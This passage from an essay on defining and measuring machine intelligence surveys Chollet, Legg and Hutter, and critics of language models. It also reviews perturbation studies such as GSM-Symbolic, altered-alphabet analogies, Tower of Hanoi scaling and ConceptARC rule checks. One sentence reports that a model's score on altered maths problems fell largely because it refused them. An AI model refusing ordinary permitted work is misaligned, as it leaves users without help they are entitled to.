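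Chollet also differs from Krakauer and colleagues about what a system should economise on. He mentions computation, time and energy only as optional additions, and he warns against equating intelligence with finding the shortest rule that fits. Suppose a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both, but it mislabels a third point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet picked the example to make his point, and it would be easy to construct one that favours the short rule. But his example shows that remembering more can sometimes help a learner with new cases, and that using few ideas and using little experience are different strengths.

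Chollet doesn't offer his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

Psychologists make a similar distinction. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Fluid ability starts to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary usually holds up until much later. Chollet's measure is mostly about fluid intelligence, while many benchmarks for language models also reward crystallised intelligence. The two are fairly well correlated in people, which Cattell explained by proposing that people use their fluid ability to acquire knowledge. An examiner can therefore infer something about a person's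 reasoning from a vocabulary test, but the same inference may not hold for a machine that acquired its vocabulary in another way.

### Counting time

In 2025, Stefano Soatto and Alessandro Achille proposed counting time instead. A system with unlimited time and memory could solve any problem whose answers it can check, because it could try every possible program. They call such a system a savant because it succeeds without any insight. They argue that learning provides speed, since information from past problems shortens the search for the next solution.

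A simple calculation shows how much past experience can shorten a search. Suppose the program that solves a problem is 60 bits long. Blind search has up to 2⁶⁰ candidates to try, which takes about 37 years at a billion per second. If past experience supplies 40 of the 60 bits, only 2²⁰ candidates remain, and the search reaches the same answer in about a thousandth of a second.

Counting the time a system takes penalizes brute-force search, which a count of training examples would miss. But it also makes intelligence depend partly on hardware, and moving a program to a computer that runs twice as fast does not obviously make the program more intelligent. Counting steps instead of seconds avoids this problem, although a step in a brain is hard to compare with a step in a computer.

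### Only success counts

Shane Legg, later a cofounder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reject all such conditions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they write it as

ϒ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment that gives out rewards, such as a game, a puzzle or a whole world. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits gets about one in a billion.

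The weights favour agents that expect the world to be simple. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an agent that prefers such formulas will do badly in most of the heavily weighted environments. The preference for simplicity applies only to the environments, so the measure does not require the agent itself to be simple, small or fast.

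But breadth matters a great deal. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low because it can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks below a crude program that just records which actions have led to rewards.

Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has limited resources, the definition needn't mention them, and that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They apply the same reasoning to Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a gigantic table. "We simply do not care whether the agent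 is efficient", they write, and if the machine succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would count it as intelligent.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size. It doesn't count against Chollet's view, because the rat is assumed to learn as well as a person. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning. An agent collects rewards from its first step, so one that takes a thousand steps to learn usually ends up with less. They disagree with Chollet about the knowledge an agent starts with, because they give full credit to an agent with the right answers built in and he gives it none.

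The measure relies on *K*, which nobody can compute. The value of *K* also depends somewhat on the programming language used for the descriptions, so the ranking of two agents can change with the language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weights. Chollet objects to the idea of one absolute scale, and thinks tests of intelligence are only meaningful on tasks that matter to people.

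### The bitter lesson

Many engineers reach a similar position from experience. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" reviews 70 years of AI research. He wrote that general methods that could use more computing power repeatedly overtook programs built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. This happened in chess, where massive search won, and then in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers found the lesson bitter because their ideas had helped for a while and then held the field back.

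Sutton's lesson is about which methods work, not what intelligence is, so someone who defines intelligence as doing more with less could accept it and still say that brute force wins without being intelligent. The lesson is also less opposed to economy than it sounds, because the methods Sutton favours, search and learning, are a few short ideas that apply to almost everything. In a 2025 interview, he questioned whether language models are a good example of the lesson, given how heavily they depend on text written by people, and predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake them.

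Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the training methods behind modern neural networks, disputes the charge that language models are inefficient. In 2023 he pointed out that the largest models had perhaps a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, but knew far more than any one person. He suggested that their learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. Language models do more with less if the resource is connections, but people need far less text to learn. Hinton's comparison is also about knowledge, which Krakauer distinguishes from intelligence.

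Chen and colleagues treat efficiency as inessential to intelligence in their *Nature* comment. In a passage that the philosopher Elisa Freschi quotes in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of the players' skill at chess, but most people would expect the faster learner to do better at learning a new game, and Chollet's measure is meant to capture that expectation.

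Chen and colleagues also say that we credit other people with intelligence because of how they behave, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way. In another comment on the same page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that we do know other people have human brains and aren't secretly reading answers from a phone. Shoppers judge fruit by a quick look, but they would be right to stop if they learned that the shop also sold convincing fakes. Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in one case and poor evidence in another.

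But Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's table shows only that a conceivable system could give good answers without being intelligent.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes a more practical objection to the *Nature* comment. He argues that much of the case for general intelligence in current models rests on benchmarks, which test specific abilities under controlled conditions. Legg and Hutter could agree, because their measure covers every computable environment and a set of benchmarks is a tiny sample of those.

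### Knowledge borrowed from other people

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think the debate is wrong to compare large models with intelligent agents. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they argued that the models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking whether a model is intelligent is like asking whether a library is. When a model explains a theorem, the ability belongs to the generations of mathematicians whose work it summarises.

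One reply is that people also depend on inherited knowledge. A student who finds the area under a curve did not invent calculus, algebra or the digits from 0 to 9. If relying on such knowledge ruled out intelligence, hardly any educated person would count as intelligent. Block accepts that a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving could have its own intelligence even though people built it, just as children's intelligence is their own although their parents helped to produce it. In his view, his table is not intelligent, since someone had already thought of each of its replies. A model differs from the table, and from a library, when it gives a correct answer that nobody had written down.

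Farrell and colleagues can still reply that people made the culture, so human minds must be able to add to it as well as pass it on. Gopnik had tested a small-scale version of this with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in 2023. They asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most texts associate the ruler with drawing, but the teapot works because its base is round. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the models chose it less often. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is still useful because it turns a claim about where knowledge comes from into a prediction about what a system will do.

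### Methods that no human would use

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) object to an inference that critics often make without noticing, that a language model doesn't really have an ability if it solves a problem differently from people. They call this mechanistic chauvinism. If a model has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from the one people use, the difference is no reason to deny that it can add, and it may be better at addition than any person. But there is reason to deny that a table of memorised sums can add, because it can't handle a sum that isn't in it.

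They anticipate the objection that human thinking is the only undisputed example of intelligence we have, so it has to be the standard. They agree that researchers must start from human abilities, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. If an ability is defined partly by the biological material that carries it out, a computer lacks it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

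Millière and Rathkopf also describe the opposite mistake, in which a tester takes a failure as proof that an ability is missing. In one study, people handled sentences with nested clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this mistake with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, the refusal to see humanlike abilities in animals.

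For Millière and Rathkopf, then, a method matters only because of how many cases it covers. This puts them closer to Legg and Hutter than to Block, even though Block would also reject a lookup table and Legg and Hutter would not. Millière and Rathkopf would reject it because it breaks down on new cases. Block designed his table so that no new case can arise before the hour is up, and he still denies that it thinks. Millière and Rathkopf's objection also doesn't fully answer Krakauer and colleagues, who complain that language models are wasteful, not that they are unlike us. A Martian with an alien but elegant theory of gravity would satisfy both groups.

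### Which disagreements a test could settle

Block would agree with Legg and Hutter about what the table machine would do and how it would do it. They disagree only about whether to call it intelligent, and no experiment could settle that. No experiment could settle the dispute over the two chess masters either, as long as they only play chess. A reader frustrated by these disputes can replace "intelligent" with "successful" in some places and "quick to learn" in others, and lose very little.

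Other disagreements are about what will happen when conditions change. If a model solves logic puzzles by approximate retrieval, its performance should drop much more on puzzles with a new structure than that of an equally successful model that uses a general procedure. If it doesn't, a critic who attributed the model's success to retrieval was either wrong about how it works or underestimated how general its method is. The same experiment is therefore relevant to both Block's interest in what goes on inside a system and Millière and Rathkopf's interest in generality.

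Chollet's view also leads to a prediction, but testing it requires deciding whether the learner is the training process or the finished model. Training a language model takes a huge amount of text, which makes the process look like a slow learner. But the finished model is also capable of in-context learning, and Hinton has used this to argue that the models learn quickly. Both observations can be correct because they concern different learners. To find out how the model will cope with a new job, a tester should give it and a group of people the same few examples of an unfamiliar task and count how many each needs. The resources used in training, and whether to weigh human evolution against them, matter for a separate comparison between the training process and human learning.

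The view of models as cultural technologies is less clear. If it means only that models learned from people, everyone accepts it. If it means that models can't go beyond what people have already worked out, a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem would be evidence against it. Farrell and colleagues could answer that the solution merely combined existing ideas, but they would then need to explain how it differs from the many human discoveries that did the same, and to say in advance what sort of discovery would change their minds.

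## Experiments that change the test questions

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by changing whether the questioner knew the answer while keeping the arithmetic the same. Researchers similarly alter a language model's test items so that the intended method still works but a suspected shortcut does not, then measure how far accuracy falls. A model is robust if it stays accurate when they make changes that should not matter.

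The size of a model's drop in accuracy on altered questions means little on its own, because an alteration can make a question harder even for a solver that takes no shortcuts. Researchers therefore need to give both the original and altered questions to people as well. If people's accuracy drops by 5 percentage points and a model's drops by 30, the other 25 points need an explanation. Some of the most widely cited experiments on language models did not test people.

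### New numbers in old questions

GSM8K, a benchmark of elementary-school word problems, suits this design because its questions have been public since 2021 and have probably leaked into many models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template came with conditions, such as a total that must divide evenly, so that a program could fill in the blanks and calculate the new answer. The team, mostly at Apple, generated 50 versions of each question, creating 50 parallel tests of 100 questions each, and gave them to 25 models.

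All versions of a question need the same steps, so someone who knows the method should do about equally well on all 50 tests. The small model Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst. Most models also scored higher on the original questions than on the new versions, as would be expected if the originals were in their training data. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

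Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching questions to solved examples from their training data. Part of the evidence for this has weakened. With only 100 questions, a score of 96% has a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100), or about 2 percentage points, so a fall of 3 points could easily be luck. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models, allowing for the differences between individual questions, and found a significant fall in only eight. It also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which explained part or all of the fall in several models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility and judged that the models were good enough at arithmetic to handle them.

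They also made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. Another takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces the total to $18. Most models did worse on questions with more clauses, but the extra clauses also make the problem harder. Without scores from people, nobody can say how much of the drop is due to anything beyond that added difficulty.

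### Five small kiwis

The team's best-known alteration adds a remark that should not affect the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

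The table gives the accuracy of four models in per cent, as Mirzadeh and colleagues measured it. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
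| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Chance cannot explain the drops in the last column. Most models also did no better when given, just before they answered, eight solved versions of the same question that left out the remark.

Some of the wrong answers are hard to excuse. One question asks what Liam should pay now for 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

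Other questions are less fair. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, and adds that the buyer plans to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The correct answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might also guess that the examiner wants the donation taken into account. School problems rarely contain a number that pupils should ignore, and pupils learn to expect this. Around 1980, French researchers told young schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. Of 97 children, 76 worked out an age from the two numbers.

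The errors of the 2024 models fit well with the shortcut "use every number in the question." But Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give their questions to people, so they could not show that the models depended on this shortcut more than schoolchildren do.

### How newer models cope

The best models have since become much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes an August test that started from the same 100 questions. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when given irrelevant context. The stronger models also mostly handled rewording and format changes.

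Results on harder problems are similar. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Models with downloadable weights handled changes of wording but did badly when the text was scrambled or laid out strangely, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on some of these tasks. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, mostly because of refusals, which count as wrong answers but are not evidence of bad mathematics.

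Specially chosen changes to a question can still cause leading models to make mistakes. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) rewrites olympiad problems without changing the answers, for example by adding plausible but irrelevant information, and reports cases in which frontier models lost accuracy. Because it selected these cases as examples, they show that such weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

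Irrelevant information still lowers the accuracy of small models and of models working in languages with less training text. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% when researchers added two irrelevant numbers to school problems in Bangla. The small reasoning models in *DAGGER* (2026) did better than ordinary models but wrote about five times as much text, and they still lost 14 to 20 percentage points on similar problems. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the number of distractors from one to 50 reduced the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on mathematics from 96.5% to 80%, while the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with more than three times as many parameters fell only from 92.5% to 91%.

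Current models have more trouble when part of the question is wrong. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored 96% on a set of science tasks but 31 points less when a task rested on an invalid premise. GPT-5.5 started slightly lower and lost less. When the researchers tampered with the data instead, all eight models lost between 34 and 53 points, yet they moved through the stages of the work almost as smoothly as before. These tasks require a solver to notice a fault and act on it, whereas the problem about Oliver's kiwis only requires it to ignore a detail. Training mostly on well-formed questions does little to teach a model to handle such faults.

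### Analogies in an altered alphabet

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as people on most of the analogy problems they tried. The problems included puzzles like this one: if the string *abcd* changes to *abce*, how should *ijkl* change? Most people answer *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

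Such strings are common in textbooks and on the web, so GPT-3 could have been relying on familiar sequences. Critics tested this by inventing new alphabets. Suppose *e* and *m* swap places, so the alphabet begins *a b c d m f g h i j k l e n*. If *abcd* changes to *abcm*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijke*. The idea is the same, but a solver that uses the usual alphabet will get it wrong. *Response* (2023) used an invented alphabet and also made letters move two places instead of one. It tested people mainly to check that the new problems made sense.

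Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that language models could solve the altered problems too. They let GPT-4 write and run short programs so that it could reliably count positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. They argued that earlier models had failed at counting rather than at analogy.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and models on analogy problems with altered alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Some alphabets had letters in a new order, and others used symbols such as % and &. People solved these problems about as well as the originals, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did substantially worse. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the pattern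 was similar for most of the other analogy problems they altered, which involved grids of digits and short stories.

Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came after a given one. The models usually got this right, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. This weakens the counting explanation but does not rule it out, because a model that can find one successor when asked may still lose its place when it has to find several while working out a rule. Webb and colleagues found that a program that counts for the model removes the deficit, so at least part of the deficit was in counting, though people did not need such a program.

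Claire Stevenson, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to children. They gave children, adults and language models analogies in ordinary letters, Greek letters and arbitrary symbols. The children and adults easily applied the method to the unfamiliar characters, but the models did not. The children's success shows that transferring the method doesn't require adult expertise. Together these experiments are better evidence against the models than the kiwi problem is, because people took the same test. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

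### People also depend on content

People do not always perform so well. The argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid even though its conclusion is true, because plenty of things that need water are not flowers. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted about 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only about 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

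The same thing happens in a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule. Very few choose the correct cards, A and 7. The 7 matters because a vowel behind it would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In another version, the cards stand for drinkers, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that about three-quarters of their students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, though none of them had solved the version with letters and numbers.

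Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave language models reasoning problems that varied in content. Like people, the models reasoned better when the content was realistic and agreed with what they had probably learned about the world. So a critic who says a model can't reason because its accuracy depends on content has to say the same of people, or explain why the two cases differ.

Accepting an argument because its conclusion is true is a shortcut whether a model or a person does it. But researchers can't assume how people will do on an altered problem. Scrambling the alphabet barely affected people's performance, yet they failed a puzzle about four cards, even though both changes replaced familiar material with unfamiliar material and kept the logic the same.

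### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, another Apple study, by Farajtabar and five colleagues, instead made a puzzle bigger while keeping its rules the same. They reasoned that a general method should still work at sizes for which a model has no memorised solution.

Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs stands on one of three pegs, and the player must move it to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *N* discs, the player moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and moves the *N* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1, which gives *M*(*N*) = 2^*N* − 1. That is 31 moves for five discs, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for 15.

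Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and their accuracy soon fell to nearly zero. They also failed on larger versions of three other puzzles, including a river crossing with a small boat, in which no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi but failed after about four moves in the river crossing. Farajtabar's team suspected that examples of larger river crossings are rare on the web.

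In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in the study. The river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens was therefore enough for 12 discs (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000), and 15 discs would take about 328,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models usually wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials.

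In a revised version, Farajtabar's team dropped the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the collapse begins far below the token limit, as Lawsen also accepts, and that the first wrong move in an eight-disc puzzle typically comes at around move 40. They did not accept the program as evidence, because standard solutions to the puzzle were probably in the training data. That is a fair objection to Lawsen's experiment, but it also weakens their own, because if the models can reproduce the method from memory, something other than ignorance of the method makes them fail.

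Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to rule out answer length as the cause of failure, and the model still began to fail at about eight discs. On river crossings that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Much of the reported collapse on river crossings therefore came from puzzles with no solution, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was real.

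A solver's success rate can collapse suddenly as puzzles grow, even if its understanding stays the same. Suppose it knows the method perfectly but makes each move correctly with probability 0.99. It completes five discs, which take 31 moves, 73% of the time. It completes eight discs, which take 255 moves, 8% of the time, and ten discs about three times in 100,000 attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains that small improvements compound in the same way. If the accuracy of each move rises from 99% to 99.9%, the number of moves the solver can complete without error half the time rises from about 69 to about 693.

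Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this kind of explanation on three reasoning models. They gave the models an explicit rule for choosing each Hanoi move and numbered the discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed anyway. A constant chance of error per move did not fit their data well, so they proposed that small errors build up as the model keeps track of a growing text, until one of them tips it into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

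*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The formula fitted seven of their eight tasks well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and fitted again when the prompt forced the model to use one particular procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been switching between procedures for sums of different lengths.

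An abrupt collapse in accuracy as puzzles get harder does not by itself show that a model is matching patterns rather than reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report such collapses on nine kinds of puzzle in a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and that pattern matching would fail abruptly. But they also say that the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is roughly the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves. That chance drops abruptly for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, whether or not it is reasoning.

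If slips are the problem, checking should help, and it does. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to fresh copies of a fairly small model and accepted the first answer to lead by *k* votes. If each copy is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong copies agree, the vote is right with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote is wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the whole tower succeeds about 99% of the time. Because people had divided the task into single moves, this is evidence that models can carry out a long plan, but not that they can devise one. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models still collapsed on problems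 with many dependent steps, and letting them run code largely prevented this.

Farajtabar's team compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The comparison is reasonable if the test is meant to measure what the model can do unaided. But the team never gave their puzzles to people, and few people could dictate 1,023 moves without making a mistake or looking at the pegs. Hardly anyone would conclude from such a failure that the person had not understood the puzzle.

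### Jagged intelligence

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that are brilliant at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. Metz (2026) gives an example in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

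Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to rise together as they grow up. A teacher who sees a pupil solve olympiad problems can safely assume that the pupil can add up kiwis. The same assumption about a model may be wrong, so its users have to test the task they care about rather than a harder one that seems to include it. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that people do not always know where the gaps are.

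Some researchers draw larger conclusions from this unevenness. Ilya Sutskever, whom Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, said in 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. François Chollet told Metz that AI has many different skills but no general intelligence. Unevenness alone does not establish either claim, because "easy" here means easy for people, whose abilities also look uneven by a machine's standards. Most people can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. A model's silly mistake about a car also doesn't invalidate a correct proof, which anyone can check.

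Metz reported in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses people had noticed in 2024 and early 2025 were gone. Developers may have fixed them by improving a general ability or by training on one kind of failure after another. Only the first approach would make the next weakness less likely, and retesting the old weaknesses cannot show which approach they used.

### From a fall in accuracy to a method

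When a change that should make no difference lowers a model's accuracy but not people's, the model must have depended on something the change disturbed. This finding shows users where to be careful, but not how the model was solving the problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, the models that got worse went wrong in several ways. Some were poor at arithmetic with larger numbers, and others lost track of which number belonged to which thing in the story. Only two seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

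The answer of 185 kiwis could likewise come from a habit of using every number in the question, from a guess that the examiner wouldn't count small fruit, or from a lapse in a model that usually gets such questions right. Further tests can help distinguish these explanations. If the question says that "a few" kiwis were small, there is no number for the model to subtract out of habit. If it says that small kiwis count, the model has no good reason to guess that the examiner would exclude them. If the same model answers the same question 50 times and says 185 only three times, a lapse is the most likely explanation.

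An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. A model that still answers 190 may have identified which facts matter, or its training data may have included the kiwi problem, which has been well known since 2024. Even new alterations rule out only the shortcuts they would break, and a model that can draw on a broad enough range of solved examples could still answer many altered questions correctly. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), most studies of irrelevant remarks report similar model behavior but do not find where in the computation the error arises.

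## Experiments that check the reasoning behind correct answers

Some researchers leave the question unchanged and check the reasoning behind the model's answer. They ask the model to state the rule it found, give it other tasks that need the same rule, or have experts read its derivation. These checks can reveal that a model was right for a bad reason. They can also reveal that a model had the right idea but failed to carry it out, which its score would not show.

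### Rules for coloured grids

Much of this work uses ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that most people find fairly easy. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) picked 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside", and made ten puzzles for each. Every puzzle has a few example pairs of grids that follow one rule, and three test grids, for a total of 480 test grids. With three guesses at each test grid, GPT-4 solved at most a third of them for any concept, while people solved between 83% and 97%.

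Reasoning models' scores have since caught up with people's. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 items to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. (The same experiment appeared as a preprint in October 2025 under another title and as a NeurIPS paper in 2026.) When o3 received the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, it got 77.1% right. People, who saw pictures, got 73.0% right on their first guess. When o3 received pictures and had no tools, it got 5.6% right.

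Each model also had to state its rule in plain English. The team sorted these rules into three classes, using the puzzle designers' rules as a guide. A "correct-intended" rule expresses the idea the designers intended. A "correct-unintended" rule fits all the examples but misses that idea, and an "incorrect" rule does not fit the examples. Four annotators separately classified the same 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on about 85%.

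In one puzzle, the solver must output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. In the row 3, 5, 8, where each number stands for a colour, every number occurs once and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. If the row is 5, 3, 8, the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The rule fitted the examples and produced the right grid on the test, so the answer was scored as correct. Gemini stated nearly the same rule and also got the grid right. A person looking at coloured squares could not have made this mistake, because colours have no numerical order.

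The table shows the share of correct grids and the kind of rule that came with them, in per cent. The models worked from text and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with the intended rule | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids with no classifiable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 27.6 | 0.0 |
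| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 18.6 | 1.1 |
| People (from pictures) | 73.0 | 74.0 | 7.3 | 18.8 |

The comparison with people, 27% against 7%, is somewhat uncertain because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too vague to classify. If people had used shortcuts in all of those cases, the human figure would be 26%. That is unlikely, since only 9% of the human rules the team could classify were unintended or incorrect.

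The same data also look better for o3 as a share of all 480 items. o3 produced both a correct grid and the intended rule on 55% of them. People did so on between 54% and 68%, depending on what their unclassifiable rules meant. So o3 found the intended rule about as often as people did, or somewhat less often. It solved another fifth of the items in other ways, and its accuracy score counts both.

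### Whether an unintended rule is a fault

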